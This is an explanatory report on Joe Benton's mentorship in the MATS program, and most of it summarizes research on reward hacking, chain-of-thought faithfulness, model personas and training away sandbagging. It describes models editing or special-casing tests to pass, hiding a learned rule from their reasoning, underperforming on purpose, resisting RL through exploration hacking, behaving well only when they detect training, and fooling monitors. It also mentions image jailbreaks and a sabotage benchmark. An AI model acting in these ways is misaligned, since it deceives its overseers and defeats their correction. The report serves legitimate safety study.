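# Joe Benton's mentorship of alignment researchers in the MATS program

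## Joe Benton, the MATS program and how scholars reach his projects

Joe Benton is a researcher on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. The team studies how to get AI systems to act as people intend. Benton mentors newcomers to the field through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a nonprofit program that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a full-time research project of ten to twelve weeks. He is one of about a dozen Anthropic researchers who share a single intake of scholars, and who works with him depends on how the group divides up its projects.

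Benton came to alignment from statistics. In *About Me*, a page on his website from about 2024, he describes an Oxford doctorate under Arnaud Doucet and George Deligiannidis on the theory of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to undo the gradual addition of noise. In *Research*, he lists seven papers up to early 2024. Four are about diffusion models or close relatives, and two are about how neural networks represent the features of their input.

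He had also spent time at several safety organizations. At the nonprofit Redwood Research he worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect when a model produces an output for unusual reasons. At the Alignment Research Center he worked on formalizing heuristic arguments. He also lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the UK Frontier AI Taskforce, the government body that later became the AI Security Institute.

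On that older page, Benton describes his work at Anthropic as adversarial testing of language models. According to his MATS profile, *Joe Benton*, he works on scalable oversight and is also interested in control, chain-of-thought monitoring and alignment evaluations. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow a proof needs some way to check it other than reading it. AI control covers safety measures that should work even if the model is trying to subvert them.

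A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. To monitor it, a person or a second model reads that text for signs of trouble, which helps only to the extent that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Alignment evaluations test how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

### How MATS works

MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2026, when it added an autumn cohort in what it described as a shift to three (MATS, 2026). According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, that cohort worked in Berkeley and London for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. The next cohort runs for twelve weeks from January 19, 2027. MATS offers its members $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects (MATS, 2026). MATS has announced that applications for summer 2027 open on December 17.

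Scholars can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most scholars weekly and help when a project gets stuck. Midway through, scholars write a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium.

Ten or twelve weeks is short for a machine-learning paper, but scholars can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and mentorship. MATS says that roughly 80% of those who applied for this extension in recent cohorts were accepted. MATS now calls its participants fellows, but this report uses the older term, scholars, to distinguish them from Anthropic Fellows, who take part in Anthropic's own research fellowship.

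The program has grown a lot, though not with every cohort. In winter 2023–24 it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. MATS counted about 90 scholars and 40 mentors in summer 2024, and about 80 scholars and 40 mentors the following winter. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors (MATS, 2025), and the winter 2026 cohort had 87 scholars and over 50 mentors (MATS, 2026).

MATS planned for a record 120 scholars and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The newest count of people who took up places is 108, from MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), an analysis of the program's selection data. The count deserves a little caution because the analysis is on a website without MATS branding, but it fits the program's own alumni totals, which rose by 104, from 527 in the announcement of the autumn round (MATS, 2026) to 631 in the announcement of the winter round. The same analysis reports about 120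 offers, so the planned figure was probably close to the number of offers and somewhat above the number of scholars.

### From application to project

MATS made those 120 or so offers from a pool of about 2,200 applicants. In winter 2023–24, 429 people had applied for 63 places. This growth led MATS to introduce a central review, starting with the summer 2026 cohort. As late as summer 2025, people applied to work under a particular mentor, who reviewed their applications independently (MATS, 2025).

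The most recent MATS application round, for winter 2027, began with a general application that included written answers, the names of two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research then took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. They then chose and ranked streams, each led by a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors also ranked the applicants, often after interviews or work tests, and a matching process combined the two sets of rankings. In summer 2026, across all streams, 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place joined their first-choice stream, and 66 joined one of their top three.

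Benton's stream adds a second round of matching after the program begins. Ines, an invented applicant in the summer 2026 cohort, can illustrate it. Her choices are also invented, but the steps come from *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, MATS's description of the stream for that summer.

Ines wants to work with Benton. She cannot apply to him alone, because one application goes to all thirteen mentors in the stream, but she can mark the mentors who interest her, and she marks Benton. The stream is looking for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Her coding record is strong, and she gets in.

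The program opens with a pitch session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other safety organizations present projects they would like to see done. Scholars may also pitch their own ideas. If Benton pitches a project on reading chains of thought and a Redwood researcher pitches one on control, Ines has about a week to try both before she submits her preferences. She might build a small version of each experiment, see whether the effect she is looking for appears, and find that one needs far more computing than she expected.

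In the second week she gets her project. Her primary mentor is whoever pitched it. If she lands on the chain-of-thought project, that is Benton. If she lands on the other one, it is the Redwood researcher, whatever she marked on her application, although Benton could still join as a co-mentor. (MATS does not spell out who takes the lead when the idea came from a scholar.)

From then on Ines meets her mentors and collaborators every week. Some teams also hold short daily meetings without the mentors. The primary mentor has the main say over the project's key milestones and is the first person she asks for feedback. Co-mentors attend meetings as needed, and MATS notes that some are as involved as the primary mentor.

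This makes it hard to tell who supervised which project. A colleague may have done half the supervising on a project where MATS names Benton as the only mentor, and Benton may have spent a good deal of time on a project listed under someone else's name.

### Who mentors in the stream

Anthropic's stream existed before Benton's documented part in it. MATS's *AI Oversight + Control* lists the stream's mentors in winter 2024–25 as Ethan Perez, Fabien Roger, Newton Cheng and Mrinank Sharma, with Perez as primary mentor. The stream already had the pitch session and the rule that each project has one lead supervisor. Benton is not named there or in the list of mentors that MATS published for the whole program that winter.

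Summer 2025 is the earliest cohort for which a source names him as a mentor. MATS lists him as a mentor to four scholars: Srikar Appalaraju, Christina Lu, Emil Ryd and Chloe Loughridge. Their projects dealt with reward hacking, model personas, using weaker models to train strong ones, and AI control.

He had written papers with MATS scholars before that. MATS lists a paper on attacks against models that read images under its summer 2024 cohort, with Benton as one of fifteen authors. It lists another, on training models to admit to reward hacking, under winter 2025, with Benton as one of five. Co-authorship shows that he contributed to these papers, but not that he supervised the scholars. He may have mentored scholars informally before summer 2025, but this is undocumented.

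The group changed again during 2026. In December 2025, while applications for the summer were open, the "megastream" had thirteen mentors, eleven from Anthropic and two from OpenAI (Micah Carroll and Miles Wang). A later version of MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* also lists thirteen, with Scott Emmons and Milad Nasr instead of Carroll and Wang, and all thirteen work at Anthropic. The page that followed, MATS's *Anthropic*, lists only the eleven Anthropic researchers from the first version. Benton is listed on all three.

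MATS described the megastream in its summer 2026 material and the Anthropic stream in its autumn 2026 material, so the cohort for each is fairly certain.

The autumn description no longer says that applicants can mark the mentors they prefer, and it no longer mentions researchers from Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere at the pitch session. MATS may have kept both practices without advertising them. If it dropped them, an autumn applicant who hoped to work with Benton could not say so in advance, but was more likely to end up with someone at Anthropic.

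### What the stream studies, and what Benton does

MATS lists six research areas for the stream. The first is building model organisms, which are models that researchers give a bad behavior so they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. The second is finding tasks on which larger models behave worse than smaller ones. The others are resistance to red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), AI control, scalable oversight, and security.

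This list is a poor guide to Benton's own work. In winter 2024–25, MATS presented four of the six areas, in nearly the same words, as Ethan Perez's research interests. The list includes two of Benton's stated interests, scalable oversight and control, but does not name chain-of-thought monitoring or alignment evaluations.

The topic labels beside each mentor help only a little more. In the December 2025 version, all thirteen mentors, including Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models, had the same four labels. By autumn the labels differed between mentors, and Benton's were misalignment science, AI control and monitoring, and adversarial robustness and safeguards.

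Most of the projects with his name on them involve how developers train a language model. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. Developers then usually train it further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they show it example answers and adjust it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike SFT, RL doesn't need someone who can write a good answer, only a person or program that can recognize one.

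When recognition fails, a model can reward hack, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a model's score on a programming task is the share of automatic tests its code passes. It can write a program that works, or one that detects the tests and returns the expected results. Both get full marks, and RL reinforces whichever the model wrote. The model's chain of thought might reveal the trick, if it writes the trick down.

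A different failure is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Its score accurately reflects what it did but understates what it could have done. Developers can try to train this behavior away with better demonstrations or stricter scoring, which is straightforward as long as someone can do the task well or grade it reliably.

There may be nobody capable enough to provide good demonstrations or reliable scores for a very capable model. Developers then have only weak supervision, meaning demonstrations or scores from a supervisor less capable than the model. A model that imitates a weak supervisor perfectly may get no better than the supervisor, and a model that is holding back can look to that supervisor as if it is doing its best.

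## Scholars' work on reward hacking, visible reasoning and model personas

MATS scholars have done at least six projects with Benton as listed mentor or co-author. In the best documented, *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a method for getting a small model to mention its own reward hacks. Two more projects match papers that Benton did not write. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding models cheat, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the characters a language model can play.

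The oldest project dates from summer 2024. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models and found that images built to make one model misbehave rarely worked on any other. The partial exceptions were nearly identical models.

Chloe Loughridge's AI control project used SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage and monitoring that Benton co-wrote. The project probably led to *Optimizing AI Agent Attacks With Synthetic Data* (2025), by Loughridge, Colognese and colleagues.

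| Cohort | Scholar | Subject | Benton's documented role | Resulting paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | Dan Valentine, James Chua | Attacks on models that read images | Co-author | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Winter 2025 | Marvin Li, Andy Arditi | Getting models to mention their reward hacks | Co-author; adviser on an earlier study by the same pair | Turpin and colleagues |
| Summer 2025 | Srikar Appalaraju | Measuring reward hacking | Listed mentor | Zhong and colleagues (neither Appalaraju nor Benton is an author) |
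| Summer 2025 | Christina Lu | Model personas | Listed mentor | Lu and colleagues (Benton is not an author) |
| Summer 2025 | Emil Ryd | Training a model to stop underperforming on purpose | Listed mentor | See the next section |
| Summer 2025 | Chloe Loughridge | AI control | Listed mentor and co-author | Loughridge and colleagues (probable match) |

MATS's list of mentors does not reliably show who wrote the papers. Benton is not an author of the papers closest to Appalaraju's and Lu's projects. This can happen when a project changes direction or supervisor after the summer ends, or when a mentor gives advice but does not do enough to count as an author.

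### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually rewards only the final answer, so a model has no obvious reason to hide how it got there. If it learns a new trick, one might expect the trick to appear in its chain of thought. Arditi, Li and colleagues tested this on invented loan applications in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025).

The scholars told a 7-billion-parameter chat model to judge whether each loan applicant was likely to repay, but rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason.

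The model's reasoning had still changed. One test application described a 65-year-old administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model wrote that this gap was too small to be a major concern when he was Canadian, but that it made default a serious risk when he was American and every other detail was the same. Either response, read alone, would look like an ordinary credit assessment.

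The researchers then switched the nationality in the application, kept the model's written reasoning, and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its own slanted text. One reader objected that the model had probably made its decision based on nationality before writing the reasoning, and was using the text as a convenient place to store that decision, a habit that more training might remove. The researchers agreed with much of this. When they let the model add to the old reasoning before answering, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When they also deleted the second half of the reasoning, about 37% stayed the same.

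Benton suggested an analysis that helps explain why the model did not cite nationality. The researchers had also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule, they checked whether the untrained model was more likely to give the rewarded answer when it cited the relevant attribute. When it was more likely, RL tended to make citing the attribute more common, and when it was less likely, RL tended to make citing it rarer. The shifts were small, but they are consistent with RL strengthening what a model already does, which would explain why a model that never cites nationality does not learn to cite it.

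According to the study's credits, Arditi designed and ran the experiments and wrote them up, Li worked on earlier training runs, and Benton and Turpin advised throughout. The credits are the clearest record that Benton advised Arditi and Li before summer 2025, when MATS first named him as a mentor. The researchers called the study preliminary. MATS lists Arditi and Li as its scholars only on the paper that followed.

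### Training a model to mention its hacks

If RL cannot strengthen a behavior that a model doesn't already show, one remedy is to train the model to show it before RL. Turpin and colleagues call their version verbalization fine-tuning.

They took multiple-choice exam questions and added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, using seven kinds of cue in all. One was a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor favored option A. Another was a black square marking the wrong option, after a series of examples in which the square had marked the right one. A third was metadata containing an answer, which looked as if someone had leaked it by accident.

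The first stage used only two of them, chosen at random. The researchers looked for questions on which their model, Llama 3.1 8B, switched to the cued answer without mentioning the cue. For each question, they took Llama's reasoning from when it had no cue and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it as lightly as possible so that it reached the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. They then used SFT to train Llama to imitate the edited reasoning. They also included questions on which the cue had made no difference, paired with ordinary reasoning, so that Llama would not learn to cite a cue every time.

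The second stage was RL with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by giving that answer. On the rest, it earned its reward by answering correctly. This stage used all seven cues, including the five that the researchers had held out of the fine-tuning. Those five were the main test, because the model had learned to mention other cues but had no examples of mentioning these.

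The researchers compared the result with two baselines. One model went straight into RL. The other went through the same RL after consistency training, which teaches a model to reason as if the cue were absent.

Their main measure is the share of all responses that are hacks the model does not mention:

undetected hacks = (1 − share of hacks mentioned) × share of responses that are hacks

Out of every 100 responses from the model that had verbalization fine-tuning and then RL, practically all follow the cue, and 94% of those mention it. That leaves (1 − 0.94) × 100, or 6, undetected hacks. The table shows the same calculation for the other models, with some entries rounded or worked backward from the published rates.

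| Per 100 responses, held-out cues | Hacks | Hacks mentioned | Undetected hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before RL | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Consistency training, before RL | 2 or 3 | almost none | 2 or 3 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning, before RL | about 11 | about 5 | 6 |
| Original model, after RL | 99 or more | 11 | 88 |
| Consistency training, after RL | 99 or more | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning, after RL | 99 or more | 94 | 6 |

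The method raises the share of hacks that the model mentions from 8% in the original model to 43% after fine-tuning and 94% after RL, but it does not reduce hacking. Per 100 cued questions, the total number of hacks rises from about 11 before RL to nearly 100 after it, while the number undetected stays at 6. Since every cue points to a wrong answer, a developer who looked only at the 6% undetected rate would miss that the model gets almost every cued question wrong.

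Before RL, consistency training looks better than verbalization fine-tuning because it reduces hacking. But RL then rewards the model for relearning to use the cues, and by that point the model has lost what little tendency it had to mention them. Verbalization fine-tuning has the advantage that a model can mention the cue and still get the reward.

When a model admits to a reward hack, Turpin and colleagues suggest either using the admission to find and fix the flaw in the reward before training again, or discarding the response. They warn against penalizing admissions during training, because earlier work found that this teaches models to hide their hacks.

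The 94% may overstate how well the method works, though. By the end of RL, the model mentions a cue almost every time. In this experiment it also hacks almost every time, so the mentions are nearly always correct. Mentioning cues this often would cause false alarms in a model that hacked only occasionally.

To check for this, the researchers averaged two rates: how often the model mentions a cue that changed its answer, and how often it avoids attributing its answer to a cue that had no effect. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 68% before RL, peaked at 77% during it and ended at 57%. The researchers suspect that training on a more realistic mix of questions would avoid the decline, but they did not test this.

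The admissions also got vaguer. Before RL, the model often named both the cued answer and the one it would otherwise have chosen. Afterward it tended to write only that it had noticed a hint.

The results were more encouraging when the researchers ran a harder version of the experiment, leaving three cues out of both the fine-tuning and RL. The model still learned to exploit those cues, but only 15% of its responses were undetected hacks, compared with 63% for the model that went straight into RL. On questions without cues, accuracy after RL was slightly lower with the fine-tuning (about 63%) than without it (about 65%).

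These results come from one small model and a family of similar cues, and the judge that checked for admissions was told which cue to look for. The hacks were also simple enough for the model to carry out without any written reasoning. A model may have to work out a more complicated hack in writing anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that in such cases, teaching it to discuss exploits could lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

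It is less clear who supervised the project than who advised on its predecessor. The acknowledgements list many people who gave feedback and include a note that Li began the work in MATS, but they don't identify a supervisor. Turpin and the last author, Julian Michael, were at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Siegel and Turpin credit the method to "Scale researchers" in the company's account of it. Benton was the only author from Anthropic, and his share of the supervision is undocumented.

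### Visible reasoning since 2025

Other researchers have since reused the method's editing step. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes nearly the same instructions for rewriting a model's reasoning so that it mentions the cue.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares RL with an automatic search for better prompts, which changes a model's instructions but not the model itself. Both methods can produce frequent reward hacking. When the search does, the winning prompt often describes the hack in detail. Models that learned to hack through RL mention it less consistently in their reasoning, and usually only in passing. For some tasks, developers might therefore do better to optimize a prompt, which they can read, than to train the model with RL.

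The UK AI Security Institute has become more pessimistic about oversight in general. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to monitor. By December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described this as already happening. It reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also judged that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

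Verbalization fine-tuning might help with the first of these changes, since the model in the 2025 experiment learned to mention its hacks even though they needed no written reasoning. It is less clear how the training would help with the second, because a trained habit of admitting hacks is of little use in a model that can decide what to write.

### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Another way to catch reward hacking is to set tasks that a model can pass only by hacking. Zhong and colleagues built such tasks from two existing collections of programming problems, in which each problem has a written description and automatic tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the descriptions. In one problem, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3, so a correct program fails.

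The researchers told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An honest model should therefore score zero. For the more realistic collection, in which a model has to repair software spread over many files, they also checked that both the genuine repair and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic tasks when the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% when they had added a second test that contradicted the first. On short, self-contained puzzles with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the result needed to pass. In one case GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal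 to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

These rates are for 2025 models and depend heavily on the setup. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the realistic tasks, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a problem for a human and stop. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

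The benchmark also tests how well monitors detect cheating, because every passing attempt is a known cheat. When Claude models reviewed the attempts, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the realistic tasks. One attempt got through because the monitor accepted the coding model's written explanation that its change was meant to keep older code working.

The only evidence connecting Benton to ImpossibleBench comes from MATS. In its summer 2025 list, MATS gives ImpossibleBench as Appalaraju's project, with Benton as mentor, and reports that leading models hacked 30–80% of the time. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and one at Anthropic published the paper that October. They thank Appalaraju, among others, for comments and suggestions, but do not mention Benton. The shared name leaves little doubt that the project and the paper are related, but Appalaraju's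 and Benton's roles in creating the benchmark are unclear.

### Where the assistant sits among other characters

Lu studied the characters a language model can play. A model trained only to predict text can continue a pirate's speech as readily as a doctor's. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant by default. Lu tried to locate the assistant among these characters by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

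Lu and colleagues gave three open models 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five prompts and asked 240 questions with each, producing 1,200 responses. They kept the responses in which the model took on the role and averaged its activations across them. This average represents the role as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions.

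They analyzed those points with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. If you measured the height, arm length and leg length of a thousand people, most of the variation would lie along a single direction, overall size. The roles also varied mainly along relatively few directions, with between 4 and 19 accounting for 70% of the variation, depending on the model.

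The strongest direction is almost the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts are toward one end, and reviewers and consultants toward the other. The default assistant is very close to the reviewer and consultant end, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions. The later directions are harder to interpret and differ more between models.

The researchers then defined the direction more directly, by taking the model's average activations as its usual self and subtracting the average across the roles. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, points in much the same direction as the first component.

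The researchers tested whether this direction controls the models' behavior or only describes a difference between roles. They pushed the activations along it while the models were writing, using 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, which models usually play while still identifying themselves as AI. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models claim more often to be the character. Pushing further often made their writing mystical and theatrical.

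Models also drift along this axis without being pushed. Coding and practical questions kept them near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it and sometimes led to harmful replies. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced such replies without making the models less capable.

MATS's summary of the summer project already includes the component analysis and the direction that controls willingness to role-play, so the paper clearly grew out of that project. Lu is the first author, and three of the four co-authors, Jack Gallagher, Kyle Fish and Jack Lindsey, are listed under Anthropic alone. Lu's leading role is therefore well documented, but the evidence for Benton's role is the MATS listing.

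## Training a model to stop underperforming on purpose

Emil Ryd's project was one of four that MATS listed under Benton's name in summer 2025. It led to *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), which Ryd wrote with Bartsch, Benton and two others. The paper tests whether developers can train a model to stop sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, when the only supervisors they trust are much weaker than the model. They found that developers can do this if they use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and the model can't tell training from real use.

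Suppose a developer asks a model to design AI safety experiments, and the model has goals that good safety research would hinder. It could propose experiments that look sensible but produce nothing useful. A weaker model grading the proposals might score them highly, and training on those scores would reward the stronger model for underperforming on purpose.

The title of Ryd's poster calls this problem "diffuse AI control". The harm is diffuse because no single bad proposal does much damage. To do serious harm, the model has to hold back repeatedly, and each time it gives the developer another example to train on. Training helps much less against a model that can cause a disaster with a single action, because there may be no earlier examples to correct.

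### From poster to conference paper

Ryd's poster was part of the MATS symposium on August 22, 2025. Its abstract sets out the question but gives no results. The first results probably appeared that November in *Supervised fine-tuning as a method for training-based AI control*, an update on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post work in progress. The update and Ryd's paper share an author, Vivek Hebbar of Redwood Research, and both used Olympiad math problems and the same basic design. MATS dates the paper May 1, 2026, and it appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

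Part of the idea predates the project. In May 2025, Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny argued in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* that training a sandbagging model on good demonstrations might make RL work better afterward. Stastny also co-wrote the project's paper, so some of the guidance Ryd received may have come from Redwood, although MATS lists only Benton as mentor. How Benton, Hebbar and Stastny divided the supervision is undocumented.

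### Early results with demonstrations alone

The November update covers only SFT. The researchers instructed gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers to Olympiad problems. They then fine-tuned it on correct solutions, most written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 10 to 100 examples, the model almost never gave the wrong answer it had been told to give. But it recovered only 50–90% of the score it got when simply asked to solve the problems, depending on the source of the examples. Using more than about ten examples made little difference.

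Surprisingly, the examples didn't have to be correct. The smallest supervisor solved 10% of the problems and the largest solved 55%, yet training on the smallest one's solutions worked nearly as well as training on the largest one's. When the researchers sorted one supervisor's solutions at a time into right and wrong ones, training on only the wrong ones worked about as well as training on only the right ones.

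They offer several possible explanations. Even a wrong solution came from a model that was trying to solve the problem, and that effort may carry over. Weaker models may also write in a style that is easier for the sandbagging model to imitate. Or the training may have taught the model to ignore the instruction to answer wrongly.

SFT also did some damage. After training, the model did worse even when the researchers asked it for correct answers, so at least part of the shortfall came from lost ability rather than hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) raises a related concern, that demonstrations from a different model could disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think. The November researchers concluded that SFT was too blunt to rely on alone and said they would try RL next.

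### The full experiment

Ryd and colleagues set up a contest in which a red team built the sandbagging model and a blue team tried to recover its real performance. The account of the set-up and results here follows The Decoder's news report on the study, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

The red team started with gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the November update, and used RL to train it to sandbag when its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) called for it. The resulting model organisms gave plausible but deliberately wrong answers up to 90% of the time.

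The blue team had two supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, plus ten answers it knew were correct. The red team knew how the blue team planned to train the model and could prepare for it. This was meant to make the results conservative, since a real model might know less about its own training.

The tasks were Olympiad math, graduate-level science questions and competitive programming problems. Because the answers can be checked, the researchers could measure the model's true accuracy while the blue team trained it using supervisors that were often wrong.

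The main measure is the elicitation rate, which The Decoder defines as the share of the model's true capability that training recovers. In its simplest form, this is:

elicitation rate = score after training ÷ score of the same model when it isn't sandbagging

On math with Llama as the supervisor, SFT alone recovered 40% of the performance the model would have shown if it tried, and SFT followed by RL recovered 88%. When the model could tell training from deployment, SFT followed by RL recovered 36%.

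A stricter version would count only the improvement over the sandbagging score. If the model solved 5 problems while sandbagging, an 88% rate would mean it solved about 45 problems after training instead of 44, and a 40% rate would mean 23 instead of 20. The two versions give similar results as long as the sandbagging model gets almost everything wrong.

| Training | Source of supervision | Share of ability recovered |
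| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on math |
| SFT | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL | Weaker models | Almost always fails; nearly all math runs gained nothing |
| RL | Ten verified answers | Fails |
| SFT, then RL | Weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B | 88–99% |
| SFT, then RL, when the model can tell training from deployment | Llama 3.1 8B | 36% on math, 60% on science |

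When GPT-4o-mini is the supervisor, SFT alone recovers most of the performance, so RL adds little. RL matters when the supervisor is much weaker than the model. The drop to 40% with Llama differs from the November result, where the supervisor's strength hardly mattered. The two experiments used different models, and the later red team trained its models to sandbag instead of only instructing them to, so it's hard to say which change caused the difference.

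SFT on ten verified answers did nearly as well as the full two-stage method and needed no weak supervisor, which slightly weakens the case for the full method. A developer with ten such answers might use SFT alone. In safety research, though, even ten could be hard to get, because experts would have to write or check them. The November researchers said they didn't know whether developers would have 0, 1, 10 or 100.

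### Why RL needs help from SFT

Suppose the sandbagging model writes eight wrong solutions to an Olympiad problem and Llama scores each one. Llama gives the highest score to the most convincing solution, and RL makes solutions like it more common. After many rounds, the model gets higher scores but solves no more problems than before. RL alone usually failed through this kind of reward hacking when a weaker model did the scoring.

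The ten verified answers prevent this, because a wrong solution gets no reward however convincing it is. But if the model never tries a correct solution, every attempt gets the same score and RL has nothing to reinforce. When a model does this on purpose, researchers call it exploration hacking. Shlegeris and Stastny point out that it is easiest when the model already knows what a good answer looks like and can avoid anything close to it. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues showed that models built to hold back in this way can resist RL in some settings.

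Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on which answers the model tries, because the training examples come from another source. But a model that learns to answer like Llama may stop sandbagging and still do badly at math, which fits the 40% figure.

The combination works because SFT only has to stop the model from consistently answering wrongly. If two of the eight solutions are now correct, and Llama tends to score correct solutions a little higher, RL can make them more common. The model can then become much better than the supervisor it first imitated.

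This doesn't fully explain why the model goes back to solving problems instead of fooling Llama, which is as easy to fool as before. In one of the study's tests, the red team built a model that had already learned to deceive its supervisor, and combining SFT with RL still worked. The researchers think SFT had weakened the model's skill at deception enough for RL to bring out real performance. That leaves open whether a much longer RL stage would let the model relearn that skill.

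*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had found something similar under easier conditions, using models that hid their ability unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks that involved writing long texts, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. When the demonstrations were weaker but not too poor, simple RL recovered most of it, as long as the researchers could recognize a good answer. Ryd and colleagues removed that last advantage by having weaker models score the answers.

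### When the model knows it is in training

All of the good results depend on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. If it can tell, it can simply answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and go back to sandbagging afterward.

The red team tested this by giving the model clues about which situation it was in. With Llama as supervisor, the recovery rate for SFT followed by RL fell from 88% to 36% on math and from 99% to 60% on science. The 36% on math is slightly lower than the 40% that SFT alone achieved without those clues.

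In some runs, SFT reduced the sandbagging as usual, but RL then brought some of it back, because the model learned to do well in training while keeping its ability to sandbag in deployment. The November update had reported a similar weakness in SFT, which closed about 30–40% less of the performance gap when the model used the same strategy.

The obvious remedy is to make training look exactly like deployment, down to the system prompt and the format of each request. That may be hard to sustain with more capable models. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 already described models as getting better at recognizing tests and adjusting their behavior.

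The November researchers also suggested continuing to train the model on its real work while it is deployed, so that there would be no separate training period for it to recognize. The supervisor would still have to score that work well enough for the training to help.

### Are built sandbaggers a fair test?

The red team in these experiments made a model that sandbagged, rather than finding one that did so for its own reasons. Sandbagging that is easy to add to a model may also be easy to remove.

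The researchers acknowledge that because they built their models with narrow fine-tuning, the sandbagging may be more superficial than it would be in a model that had learned to deceive on its own. The success of SFT with only ten verified answers could be a sign of that. The researchers therefore describe their results as "initial evidence" that training can work against sandbagging.

The models sandbagged because a system prompt told them to, so training might also work just by making them worse at following system prompts. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports this effect in its own experiments, where training restored performance without giving the model any real aversion to sandbagging. The researchers on that study would have preferred models that sandbagged without a prompt, but they struggled to make ones that kept doing so under even weak training. If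 the same thing happened in Ryd's experiments, the method might be much less effective against a model that sandbags without being told to.

On the other hand, the red team had advantages that a real sandbagging model might lack, including nearly full knowledge of how the blue team would train the model. It is hard to know how much this offsets the sandbagging being a shallow habit. The result for models that recognize training probably transfers better, because that strategy depends only on the model recognizing when it is being trained and acting on it, not on how the sandbagging began.

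The tasks were easier to supervise than the ones the researchers are most worried about. Each was short, took a single step and had an answer that was either right or wrong. In a long research project, a model could deliberately read the wrong data file or make a small logical error, and the misleading result could waste more time than an obvious failure. Grading answers as right or wrong can't distinguish this sabotage from an honest mistake.

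*Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, a June 2026 follow-up by Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, including Benton and Hebbar, found that a weaker model's scores were less reliable for research ideas that are hard to grade, but that a more robust scorer was possible.

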